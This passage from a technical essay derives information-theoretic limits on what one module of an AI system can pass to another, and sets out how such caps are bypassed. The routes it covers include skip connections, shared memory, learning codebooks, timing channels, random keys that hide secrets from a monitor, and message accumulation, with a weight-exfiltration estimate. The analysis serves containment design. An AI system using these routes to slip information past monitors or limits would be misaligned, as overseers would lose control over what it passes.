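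The reason is easy to see from the counts. Naming one token from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, and a single 16-bit number has room for that. Noorbakhsh and colleagues give the appropriate cap for r numbers, each between −B and B and stored to a precision of ε:

r × log2(2B/ε)

For 256 numbers between −1 and 1, stored to the nearest thousandth, the formula gives about 2,800 bits per token position. It requires both a bounded range and a fixed precision, because r alone does not limit the number of possible messages.

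In exact arithmetic, one dimension would be enough to identify every prompt. Projecting a finite set of distinct vectors onto a line in a random direction keeps them all distinct with probability one, because two vectors land on the same point only if the line is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that their defence must lose information because it sends vectors through a space with fewer dimensions. That is true for arbitrary vectors, but there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and a projection can keep all of them distinct.

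Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a related result for transformers, the networks behind most language models. With probability one over the model's random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses standard smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses it.
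2. Construct one choice of weights for which the two hidden states differ. The distance is then not zero everywhere, so random starting weights almost surely keep the two prompts apart.
3. Show that a finite number of ordinary training steps almost surely doesn't move the weights onto the thin set.

They also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They also recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm can try candidates for the first token until the state matches, then do the same for the second token, and so on. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. The algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, though the theorem shows that the last one alone identifies the prompt in principle.

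Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. The errors fell mostly on common function words, while words with more content were recovered almost perfectly. This suggests that names and diagnoses would not be the first details a vector loses.

The theorem assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. A stored vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits can take at most 2^131,072 values. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that at a length of 7,623 tokens, so some prompts of that length must share a last hidden state. This limit is far above the 10 or 20 tokens in the recovery experiments.

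Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the recovery on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. The algorithm recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts. The smallest distance between the last hidden states of two prompts even grew, for example from 1.27 to 2.28 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits does not limit its messages to 4 bits, because the weights stay the same while the model runs and the variety in its messages comes from its inputs. A module that multiplies its input by 3 has a single fixed weight, yet it produces as many different outputs as it has inputs. To limit the message, an engineer has to round the hidden state. Even then, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each can carry up to 16,384 bits, about as much as 950 tokens.

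### Limits from noise and from training

Noise can limit information without any list of messages. Suppose the sender transmits d numbers and the channel adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each. If the average square of each number, called its power, is at most P, the capacity is

C = (d/2) × log2(1 + P/σ²)

Each number carries a finite amount of information only because the signal power P is limited. Without that limit, a sender could space its signals so far apart that the noise would almost never cause one to be mistaken for another. When P equals the noise variance σ², each number carries at most half a bit. When P is a million times σ², each carries at most about 10 bits.

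*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) builds such a channel into a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. Language models in such systems often ignore the documents and answer from the question and their own memory. In GRIP, the decoder gets the whole question, but each piece of retrieved evidence is first reduced to four numbers with added noise of variance 1. The idea is that the channel is too narrow to repeat the question, so training should fill it with information the question lacks.

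If each of the four numbers has a power of 1, then

C = (4/2) × log2(1 + 1/1) = 2 bits

Teng gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per step for a power of about 1. To reach 4 bits, the power would have to be 3, since 2 × log2(1 + 3) = 4. If the 1 were the total power of all four numbers, each would have a power of 0.25, and the capacity would drop to 2 × log2(1.25) ≈ 0.64 bits.

The 2 bits are a hard cap only if something in the forward pass keeps the power at 1. Teng attributes the fixed power to normalization, but the formula for the four numbers has no normalization step, and a learned matrix sets their scale. Without such a constraint, training can increase the scale, and with it the capacity, whenever a stronger signal would get more useful evidence through.

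A firmer design would force each number into the range from −1 to 1 before adding the noise. The power could then never exceed 1, so the limit of 2 bits would hold for every distribution of inputs. The fixed range would also limit how much the message could improve a guess. Braun and colleagues calculate the largest improvement with a sum, which here becomes an integral equal to 1 + 2/√(2π), or about 1.80, for one number. For four numbers the factor is 1.80^4, so the message could make a correct guess at most 10.4 times as likely, which is 3.4 bits of min-entropy leakage.

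A limit on average power gives no such guarantee. A sender could transmit zeros almost all the time and use values as large as 1,000 once in a million messages, and the average power would still be at most 1. In that one message, each of the four numbers could take about 200 values spaced widely enough for the receiver to tell them apart, so the message would convey about 30 bits.

Teng also tested the two ingredients separately, on a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. The second column is an estimate of how much information the message held about the question, an amount GRIP is designed to keep low. The third is calculated assuming a power of 1, or 32-bit numbers in the row without noise.

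| Version of GRIP | Estimated bits about the question | Limit from the formula or count, in bits | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four numbers with noise | 0.47 | 2 | 76.5 |
| Four numbers without noise | 2.38 | 128 | 74.0 |
| 4,096 numbers with noise | 10.85 | 2,048 | 72.1 |

Teng trusts the estimates only for comparing versions, because the estimator is biased in ways that depend on the number of dimensions. They do fit the arithmetic, in which a low limit requires both few numbers and noise. (GRIP also keeps the selected evidence as text for later steps, so this channel isn't the decoder's only source of evidence.)

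An engineer can also try to limit information through training alone, by penalizing whatever the message reveals. This requires estimating what the message reveals, often by training an adversary to reconstruct the input, and the estimate can be far too low. Noorbakhsh and colleagues examined adapters, small added networks that apply a learned correction δ(h) to each hidden state h. Training reduced the adversary's accuracy to about 50 percent, but a new attacker trained afterwards on the same protected vectors recovered more than 85 percent of the tokens.

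The paper also proves why the adapter could learn to defeat one adversary without removing any information about the prompt. Suppose the corrections for any two different hidden states differ by less than the states themselves do, as is typical of small adapters. Two states could merge only if their corrections differed by exactly as much as the states, so no two ever merge. The correction is therefore reversible, and the mutual information with the prompt is unchanged.

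Their preferred adapter replaces the hidden state with one rebuilt from 256 numbers, and it does much better. On legal documents, a fresh attacker's accuracy against LLaMA-2-7B fell from 96.7 to 53.8 percent at a medium penalty. On airline reviews it fell from 92.4 to 63.4 percent, although the adversary used in training reached only 50.8 percent. These reductions are substantial, but they are averages over particular documents and apply only to the attackers tried so far. Rounding each of the 256 numbers to one of two values would also cap the information available to any attacker at 256 bits per token position, and the penalty could still lower the average.

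## Whether the message is the only path

Counting the messages establishes only the first premise of the argument. The second premise, that the receiver learns about the sender only through the message, depends on how the parts of the system are connected.

### Cutting the graph

To check the wiring, we can draw the system as a graph, with a box for each computation and an arrow for each value passed between them. A cut is a line through this graph that separates the sender from the receiver. Any information the receiver gets about the sender has to cross this line, so the count must include every arrow that crosses from the sender's side to the receiver's.

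Suppose k arrows cross, carrying messages M1 to Mk with N1 to Nk possible values. If the receiver's side starts out with no information about X, then

I(X;Y) ≤ H(M1, …, Mk) ≤ log2 N1 + … + log2 Nk

*Generalized Cut-Set Bounds for Broadcast Networks* (2013) uses the same step for communication networks, where the entropy of everything that crosses a set of links is at most the sum of the links' capacities. The sum can exceed the actual entropy when several links carry related messages.

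For example, suppose the robot's designers also send the planning module a thumbnail of 8 × 8 grey pixels so that it can detect when something covers the lens. With 256 shades, each pixel takes 8 bits, so the thumbnail takes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 bits. This raises the cap across the cut from 72 bits to 584, and an engineer who counted only the codes would underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

Every line that separates the sender from the receiver gives a valid limit, so the smallest limit is the most useful. If the vision module passed everything through an internal layer with 1,000 possible values before it picked its codes, the planning module could receive at most 9.97 bits. For error-free links, *Cut-Set Bounds on Network Information Flow* (2013) notes that this limit equals the max-flow bound, which treats the links as pipes and their capacities as the pipes' widths.

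Real systems have loops and memory, which make it hard to see where a line should go. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) unroll the graph in time, so that each module gets one copy per time step and its memory becomes an arrow from one copy to the next. Notes stored in the planning module a second ago then show up as an input like any other. Arrows that run back from the receiver to the sender don't add to the sum. A query from the planning module about whether anyone is near the door might make the codes more useful, but there would still be only 2^72 possible replies.

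Measuring whether each arrow carries information about X can't replace this exercise, as an example from Venkatesh and colleagues shows. Node A holds a bit and node C generates a random one. A sends node B a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they match, and C sends B the random bit. Neither arrow alone has any statistical relation to A's bit, but B can work it out from both. Measuring what each arrow adds to all the others also fails, because if A sends the same message by a second route, neither copy adds anything to the other.

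Their definition therefore counts an arrow as carrying information if some subset of the other arrows makes it informative. With 20 other arrows, that means about a million subsets to try. Adding up capacities avoids this search. In the original example, a line drawn around A crosses a single one-bit arrow, so B can learn at most 1 bit about what A holds.

### What the receiver already knows

The planning module usually starts with some information of its own, so the limit needs a term for S. By the chain rule, the total information that the message and the side information give about X is

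I(X;M,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;M|S)

The last term is at most log2 N, because the cap also holds with S fixed, so

I(X;M,S) ≤ I(X;S) + log2 N

If the planning module computes its state Y from M and S alone, the data processing inequality extends this limit to I(X;Y). The cap therefore limits how much the message adds to the module's information about X, but not the total, because the cap has no effect on I(X;S).

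Suppose both modules receive the same image, which has 10,000 bits of entropy. The planning module gets all 10,000 bits from its own input, so the message adds nothing, and the formula gives only an upper bound of 10,072 bits. The 72-bit cap on the message still holds, but the codebook doesn't keep faces in the image from the planning module.

A secret combined with a random key is harder to spot. Suppose the secret is 1011 and the receiver already holds the random key 0110. The sender compares them digit by digit, as with the two coins earlier, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and sends 1101. This message could come from any of the 16 possible secrets, each under a different key, so it reveals nothing about the secret on its own. Neither does the key, but the receiver can combine the two to recover all 4 bits.

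The formula holds here with equality, since 4 = 0 + log2 16. Monitoring fails because an auditor who measured the information between messages and secrets would get zero even though every secret passed in full. Counting the possible messages avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on what the messages seem to carry. Nobody has to plant a key, since a random seed or a noisy sensor reading that both modules can see would work as one.

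Side information also affects how often the receiver guesses correctly. In the earlier example, a receiver with one 72-bit message had about 4 chances in a billion of naming one of 2^100 equally likely values. If S rules out all but 2^72 of those values, it contributes only 28 bits, but the message can then single out the right value, and the receiver succeeds every time.

### Kinds of bypass

A bypass is a route by which information reaches the receiver outside the counted message. Shared inputs are probably the most common kind, and designers often include them on purpose. For example, Teng gives GRIP's decoder the whole question at full width and narrows only the evidence channel.

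A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Networks use skip connections widely because they make training easier. If the quantizer is inside the layer, the skip connection bypasses it. For example, a layer might round a number h and then add h back. For h = 2.3, the output is 2 + 2.3 = 4.3. Each value of h gives a different output, so the receiver can recover h exactly despite the rounding.

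Quantizing one layer also has little effect if other layers pass vectors between the same two modules. The problem arises whenever someone states a cap for a whole pathway. Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, describes a robot controller in which a codebook passes at most 80 bits, and calls this the binding limit on the route from observation to action. It is a limit on the route for one use of the codebook if the decoder that produces the actions reads only the codes. If the decoder also read a camera feature, or joint positions that depend on what the robot has just touched, those would have to go into the sum. (Even a valid 80-bit cap wouldn't prove that a better vision encoder is useless, because it could choose the 80 bits better.)

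Shared memory is easy to overlook because people rarely think of it as an interface. If the sender can write to a file, database or log that the receiver can read, information can bypass the bottleneck, and a one-kilobyte note can carry 8,192 bits.

The codebook itself can become shared memory if it keeps learning after deployment. In the usual training method, each update moves the chosen entry e part of the way towards the encoder's vector z. With a step of one tenth, the new entry is

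e′ = e + 0.1 × (z − e)

A receiver that knows a codebook entry before and after the update (e and e′) can recover the unquantized vector, up to rounding error, as z = e + 10 × (e′ − e). An entry of 64 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 2,048 bits. The cap on information therefore holds only if the codebook is frozen, or at least doesn't learn from the inputs in question.

Language models have a bypass behind every token. When a transformer writes a word, it also stores internal vectors for that position at every layer, and later positions use attention to read those vectors. The vectors depend on everything the model had read up to that point, and they are large. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer keeps 32 × 2,048 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits for each token, although the token itself carries at most 17.2 bits. Two positions within one transformer therefore don't have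 a token-sized bottleneck between them. Two separate models that exchange only text do have one, until someone lets the second model read the first one's stored vectors to save computation. (Stored vectors that depend only on text the receiver also has add no information about X beyond that text.)

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) trains a language model to reason in a short sequence of reserved tokens. Its stated limit applies to the information passing through the hidden states at those tokens' positions, not through the tokens themselves.

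### Discrete-Valued Neural Communication

In the 2021 method Discrete-Valued Neural Communication, the bit count for a message can be correct even though information can travel by several other routes. Liu and colleagues designed the method to quantize what the parts of a network send to one another. It splits a vector into G pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of L entries in a shared codebook, so the result can take at most L^G values. An illustration in the paper uses 15 pieces and 30 entries, which gives 15 × log2 30 = 73.6 bits, almost the same as the robot's message. Liu and colleagues added this step to three kinds of network, and the cap covers something different in each.

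In a transformer, the parts that communicate are the positions in the input sequence, here pieces of an image. Each position holds a vector, and attention gives it a weighted mix of vectors from the other positions. The method quantizes that mix:

output = residual + q(attention result)

Here q is the quantization step, and the residual is the position's own vector, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged. Because q comes after the mixing, the information from all the other positions has to fit in one 73.6-bit message.

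Liu and colleagues quantize attention only in the last two layers. In every earlier layer, a position receives the attention output at full precision and adds it to its own vector, which the residual path carries to the end of the network. A position may therefore already have everything it needs from the others before any quantization happens. Because the earlier layers pass continuous vectors between positions, quantizing the last two puts no useful cap on the total information a position receives. It only limits what those two layers can add to what the position already has, which is at most 2 × 73.6 = 147 bits.

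The recurrent network has six modules, of which four are active at each time step. With z_i for the state of module i and x for the current input, one step runs as follows:

1. An active module computes ẑ_i = RNN(z_i, x), where RNN is the module's own update rule. An inactive module keeps its old state, so ẑ_i = z_i.
2. Attention over all six results gives module i a mix h_i.
3. The new state is ẑ_i + q(h_i).

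The state z_i stays continuous, which doesn't weaken the cap because z_i is the receiver's own memory. However, every active module reads the input x directly, so the limit on h_i doesn't limit how much information the module receives about x. In one experiment, the network adds up a sequence of numbers, which reach the active modules without passing through a codebook.

An inactive module is better isolated. By these equations, information about the current input x can reach it only through q(h_i), so given its old state, its new state has at most L^G possible values. But the network uses x to choose which modules are active, so a module's inactivity also carries some information about x.

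In the graph network, each node represents an object in a scene, and the network predicts how the objects will move. Node i has a state ζ_i, and the action applied to its object is a_i. For each other node j, the network computes an edge vector ε_ij from the states of both nodes. It then updates node i by

change in ζ_i = f(ζ_i, a_i, q(Σ_j ε_ij))

Each node's own state and action stay continuous, but the quantized message is the only path from node j to node i within a step. The method quantizes the sum of the edge vectors, so in a scene with five objects, a node's four neighbours share one message. If it quantized each edge separately, the cap on information would be four times as high.

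The starting states are the remaining weakness, because one image-processing network computes all of them from the same picture. Node i's state may therefore describe the other objects before any message arrives. The cap limits only what the message adds, as it does when two modules see the same image.

| Network | What the method quantizes | What stays continuous | What the cap covers |
|---|---|---|---|
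| Transformer | Attention results in the last two layers | The residual path and attention in all earlier layers | What the last two layers add |
| Recurrent modules | The attention result at each step | Each module's state, and the input to active modules | What modules learn from one another beyond the input they read |
| Graph network | The sum of the edge vectors into each node | The node's state and action | What the other nodes add in one step |

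Liu and colleagues wanted better generalization, not containment, so none of this is a defect by their own standards. The conference version, *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, presents the constraint as a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference that steers what a network learns, and its main theorems concern generalization. The transformer did benefit, even with its residual path open. On a visual reasoning benchmark, its accuracy on one class of questions about relations between objects rose from 76 to 88 percent with eight pieces per vector.

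One of the paper's side experiments suggests that improving performance can conflict with limiting what each module knows about x. Quantizing the inputs to the recurrent modules, instead of the communication between them, beat no quantization on the adding task but did much worse than quantizing the communication. Limiting what each module knows about x would require quantizing those inputs. The paper also suggests combining discrete and continuous communication in future work, which may well help performance but would add another path around the bottleneck.

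### Timing as part of the message

The timing of a message can also carry information. A symbol that never changes can still carry up to log2 1,000 = 9.97 bits if it can be sent at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments. If the robot's vision module can send its codes at any one of 1,000 such moments, the cap rises from 72 bits to about 82.

Timing adds more information if the codes are sent separately. If eight codes are each sent in a different one of 1,000 time slots, there are about 2.4 × 10^19 ways to choose the slots. That adds 64.4 bits and nearly doubles the cap, from 72 to 136.4 bits.

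Information theory has included time from the start. Shannon allowed symbols of different durations and defined the capacity of a noiseless channel through N(T), the number of different signals that fit into a time T:

C = lim (log2 N(T)) / T, as T grows

For a teletype with 32 symbols of equal length, this comes to 5 bits per symbol, the same as a simple count. In telegraphy, where a dash takes twice as long as a dot and spaces have their own lengths, Shannon's formula gives 0.539 bits per unit of time.

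The formula gives a surprising answer for a module that always sends the same code but can hold it for either one or two units of time. A count of codes gives N = 1 and a cap of log2 1 = 0 bits. But every signal of length T starts with either a short code or a long one, so

N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 2)

These are the Fibonacci numbers. There are 89 different signals of length 10, and the capacity is log2 1.618 = 0.694 bits per unit of time, with all the information carried by the durations.

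Timing can carry information even when delays are irregular. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1994) considers a link that feeds single bits into a queue, which serves them at an average rate of μ per second. The link's capacity is higher than μ bits per second, because the sender can also encode information in the times at which bits join the queue.

Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated how much information timing alone can carry through a queue with one server. The capacity is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, and even then it is about 0.53 bits (1/e nats) per average service time. With an average service time of 10 milliseconds, identical empty packets could convey about 53 bits per second.

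Random delay is a poor way to close a timing channel, because the receiver doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the delays. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) showed in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* that a decoder built for exponential delays reaches the same rate for any server whose delays have stable long-run statistics. They also found an achievable rate for a server that adds delays to jam the signal.

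Arrival times carry information to the receiver only if they can affect its state. Within a single pass through a network they usually can't, because the next layer computes the same result however long it waits for its input. Delays often do matter on a robot that acts in real time, because the planning module may act on old codes, or read the battery level a few more times, before the new codes arrive. A delay can reveal something about the input even if nobody intended it to, as when a vision module takes longer on crowded scenes.

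The robot's designers could close this route by releasing exactly eight codes at every tick of a fixed clock. If the vision module hasn't finished in time, the link must still send something, such as the previous codes, without a marker that the planning module can read. A skipped message or an error flag adds a possible value, which has to be included in the count.

### Before asserting a cap

Suppose an engineer wants to state that the planning module gets at most 72 bits about an image from one message. The claim needs four things behind it:

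1. A definition of X, Y and the period. Here X is one camera image, Y is the planning module's state just before the next tick, and one message arrives in between.
2. A list of every arrow that crosses the line in the program that actually runs on the robot, including files, caches, clocks, error flags and learning updates.
3. A count of the values that the receiver can distinguish on each arrow. The cap is log2 of the product, so one forgotten vector is enough to make 72 the wrong number.
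4. An account of S. If the planning module's other inputs are independent of the image, 72 bits is the limit on everything it learns. If they aren't, the claim has to be "at most 72 bits beyond what S reveals".

A simple test of the list in step 2 is to run the planning module twice with the same message, arrival time, side information and random seed, but with different images in front of the camera. If the resulting states differ in even one bit, some other arrow crosses the line. Identical states are weaker evidence that none does, since a bypass might open only for rare images, such as those that trigger an error. A firmer approach is to run the two modules on separate computers connected only by a link that accepts 72 bits per tick. The line in the diagram then corresponds to a physical cable, which an inspector can check without understanding either network.

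## What many messages add up to

The robot's 72-bit cap applies to a single message, but its owner probably cares about a whole task. The vision module may send thousands of messages during that task, so it can still pass on a lot of information in total.

### Adding up the bits

Suppose the vision module sends T messages, M1 to MT, about the same X. The chain rule splits the total information into one term per message:

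I(X; M1, …, MT) = I(X; M1) + I(X; M2 | M1) + … + I(X; MT | M1, …, MT−1)

Each term is what one message adds to the earlier ones. No term can exceed the entropy of its message, which is at most log2 N, so

I(X; M1, …, MT) ≤ T × log2 N

Counting gives the same answer, since there are N^T possible sequences.

- The 72-bit interface, used 1,000 times, can convey up to 72,000 bits. At ten messages per second, this takes 100 seconds.
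- A text of 10,000 tokens, at 17 bits each, can convey up to 170,000 bits.

A sender can reach the limit by cutting X into 72-bit pieces and sending them in order. An uncompressed colour image of 128 × 128 pixels takes 393,216 bits, so 5,462 messages can convey it exactly, in about nine minutes. The earlier guessing example needs only two messages. One 72-bit message left the receiver almost no chance of naming the right one of 2^100 equally likely values, but a second raises the cap to 144 bits, so the receiver can be right every time.

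### When the sender can stop early

If the sender decides when to stop, the stopping point is itself information. The correct count adds up the sequences of every length from zero to T:

1 + N + N² + … + N^T

With N = 2 and at most three messages, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible sequences, which carry up to 3.91 bits. Counting only full-length sequences would give 3 bits. The error is larger with N = 1. If a module can only repeat one code, up to 1,000 times, the receiver can count the repetitions, and the 1,001 possible counts carry up to 9.97 bits, whereas counting only full-length sequences would give zero. For the robot and the 64-token texts counted earlier, the correction is far too small to matter.

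Designers sometimes limit the average length and leave the maximum open. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, derive what such a limit is worth. Let L be the length of a text in tokens, including a stop symbol at the end. Position t adds information only if the text gets that far, which happens with probability P(L ≥ t), and it then adds at most κ bits. These probabilities sum to the average length, E[L], so

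information in the text ≤ κ × E[L]

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens plus the stop symbol, κ is at most 17.2 bits. Combining this with Fano's inequality gives a minimum average length. To name one of 2^100 equally likely values with 99 percent accuracy, a receiver needs at least 98.9 bits, so the text must average at least 5.8 tokens. (The stop symbol has to count as a token. Otherwise the module with one code would have κ = 0 and still convey a number through its length.)

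A limit on the average number of messages per task gives weak protection against rare bursts. A robot that averages ten messages per task could send none in 999 tasks and 10,000 in the next. Those 10,000 messages can carry 720,000 bits, more than enough for the whole image.

### When the receiver can ask questions

When the planning module asks questions, T answers still carry at most T × log2 N bits, but those bits can be far more useful.

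Twenty yes/no answers can identify one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 items. The receiver can also choose each question based on the previous answers, so the twentieth could be any of 2^19 = 524,288 different questions. The sender doesn't need to know in advance which part of its information matters.

Computer scientists study this advantage with a problem called INDEX. Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob wants the bit at position i, but only Bob knows i. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) proves that if only Alice can send, she must send a number of bits proportional to n, even if both parties use random numbers and tolerate some errors. If Bob can first send i, which takes about log2 n bits, Alice can answer with a single bit.

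Suppose an image determines the answers to 10,000 independent yes/no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the robot's planning module needs one of those answers, chosen at random.

- Without a question, the vision module has to spread its 72 bits over all 10,000 facts, an average of 0.0072 bits each. Even with the best possible encoding, the planning module gets its fact right at most 55 percent of the time.
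- With a question, which takes 14 bits, a one-bit answer makes it right every time.

The second exchange conveys 1/72 as much information about the image. Who picks the questions therefore matters more than how many bits each answer can carry when the goal is to keep a particular fact from the receiver.

### Erasing memory between messages

Suppose the designers erase the planning module's memory after every message. The module then never holds more than 72 bits from the interface about the image, which limits what someone could learn by copying its memory. But erasure doesn't limit how much passes through the module over time. Each message can influence a movement, a log entry or an outgoing message before the erasure, and someone who collects those could piece together up to 72,000 bits from 1,000 messages.

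Erasing the vision module's memory as well can limit the total to 72 bits. If the image stays the same and the module has no clock or random numbers, it sends the same eight codes every time. Random numbers alone would let it exceed that limit. The module could pick one of 1,024 pieces of the image at random for each message and send a 10-bit label with 62 bits of content. After about 7,700 messages on average, a collector would have every piece, or 63,488 bits in all.

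Erasure doesn't prevent long tasks either. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without an error. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move was handled by a separate call to the model, which received only a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and kept collecting others until one was three votes ahead of every other.

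Each call needed surprisingly little information from the previous one. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3^20 possible positions, which take 31.7 bits to encode, and the previous move adds at most 6.9 bits. With the most compact encoding, a million-step computation could therefore run on fewer than 39 bits per step, about half of one robot message. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, describes the same arrangement for a second puzzle and notes that discarding the history prevents old errors from accumulating in the model's input.

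### Limited communication inside a transformer

A single language model may also need many steps to make up for narrow communication. To write a token, a transformer must bring information from earlier positions to the latest one. The stored vectors that carry it can hold a million bits per token, but in *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) conjecture that models can reliably use only a small part of that capacity. They formalize the conjecture as the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

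A BAPO is a simplified mathematical model of a transformer. It cuts the input into a prefix and a suffix, and information about the prefix can cross the cut in two ways:

- The prefix bandwidth, a, is the number of bits in a summary of the prefix. The summary can't depend on the suffix, because a transformer processes each position without access to later ones.
- The attention bandwidth, b, is the number of individual prefix tokens that the suffix can select and read in full.

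The answer has to come from the a bits, the b tokens and the suffix, and it has to be correct wherever the cut falls. Computation on either side of the cut is unlimited. A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if a or b has to grow with the input length.

INDEX needs only one attended token and no summary, because the suffix contains the position to look up, as Bob's question did. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) needs a one-bit summary and no attention.

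Majority, the problem of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, is hard. The summary must convey how many ones the prefix contains, which takes about 10 bits for 1,000 digits and 20 bits for a million. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary must still grow in proportion to log2 n even if the suffix can read n^0.99 of the n digits individually. Another hard problem is reachability, or whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

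The proofs use the same kind of counting argument as the bit cap. A summary of *a* bits has only 2^*a* values, so among more than 2^*a* prefixes, two must share a summary. Each proof constructs these prefixes so that the attended tokens are also the same, then finds a suffix for which the two correct answers differ. The BAPO receives the same information in both cases, so it must get one wrong.

Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 100 examples of each problem at each length. Most did consistently well on the easy problems, but none beat guessing on the hard ones at length 200. The same pattern appeared with hotel reviews, where finding one negative review was much easier than deciding whether most were positive.

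That limit applies to a single output token. If the model can write intermediate tokens and read them back, a = 2 and b = 3 are enough for any decidable problem, meaning any problem that some program always answers correctly in finite time. In the proof, the BAPO simulates a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The BAPO writes out the tape and the machine's state after every step. Each new token then depends on only a few earlier ones, so two bits and three tokens always carry enough information to produce it. However, copying the whole tape at every step can take an impractical number of tokens.

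### How many tokens it takes

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, calculate how many reasoning tokens some hard problems require when bandwidth is fixed. They extend the earlier proof to show that, unless the BAPO writes enough tokens to examine a fixed share of the input, two inputs with different answers can look identical to it at every step. It then writes the same reasoning for both and reaches the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

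| Problem | Reasoning tokens required | Reasoning tokens that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n digits | proportional to n | proportional to n log n |
| Whether two of n numbers add up to a target, ignoring multiples of a fixed number | proportional to n | proportional to n |
| Reachability with n points and m links | proportional to m | proportional to n² |
| Following k pointers through a list | not established | k |

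The last column needs an extra restriction because the original BAPO can solve any yes/no problem on an n-token input in n + 1 tokens, even an undecidable one. It copies the input once, so one side has a complete copy wherever the cut falls. That side has unlimited computing power and can pass the answer across in one bit. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore require that a BAPO with the same limits be able to compute the summary itself.

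Some hard problems, such as pointer following, don't need a long text. Each list entry gives the position of the next one to read, so the model looks up one entry per token and can ignore the rest. Following 20 pointers takes 20 tokens, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million.

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on the first three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 examples of each size. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and number matching at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75 percent.

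They then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in a fixed number of words. For number matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words made it nearly perfect at size 101. On the majority task, the model often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. These results fit the theory but don't show that bandwidth is the cause, because a model that works through a list item by item would also use tokens in proportion to the list's length.

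On ordinary benchmarks, the benefit of writing out steps depends heavily on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared three models with and without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, but by at most 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual questions. Kurtulush interprets the gains as the result of getting around limited capacity in a single pass, though the computation done between tokens could also explain them. The theorem behind that interpretation doesn't show which explanation is right, because for these models it guarantees failure only on prompts whose length is a number with more than 10^34 digits.

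BAPO's small bandwidths are a hypothesis about how much bandwidth trained models can use in practice, and the transformer architecture doesn't enforce them. Even if every step had such a narrow channel, enough steps could still solve any decidable problem.

### Limiting the number of uses

If T is unbounded, a narrow interface limits the rate of information but not the total. At ten messages per second, the robot's link carries up to 720 bits per second, or about 62 million bits per day. This doesn't protect a 64-bit password, which fits in the first message, but it may be slow enough to protect something large. The weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 1.28 × 10^11 bits and would take at least 5.6 years to send.

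A cap on the whole task requires a counter that neither module can reset. If the designers allow 1,000 bits, the link has to shut off after 13 messages, which carry at most 936 bits. The count also has to continue across tasks that involve the same secret. Otherwise, 100 tasks in one house, each with its own 936-bit limit, could reveal up to 93,600 bits about that house.

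## Information and the results of computation

A counter that shuts off the link after 13 messages limits information only in Shannon's sense. A message can contain no information in this sense and still give the receiver a result it could never have computed itself.

Suppose the operator gives both of the robot's modules the same 2,048-bit number, the product of two 1,024-bit primes. No publicly known method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a practical time. The vision module, though, has an enormous computer and factors the number with a deterministic program. It sends the smaller prime in 15 messages of 72 bits, and the planning module finds the other prime by dividing once.

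Let X be the shared number, A the vision module's state and M all 15 messages together. The number determines the messages, so H(M|X) = 0 and

I(A;M|X) ≤ H(M|X) = 0

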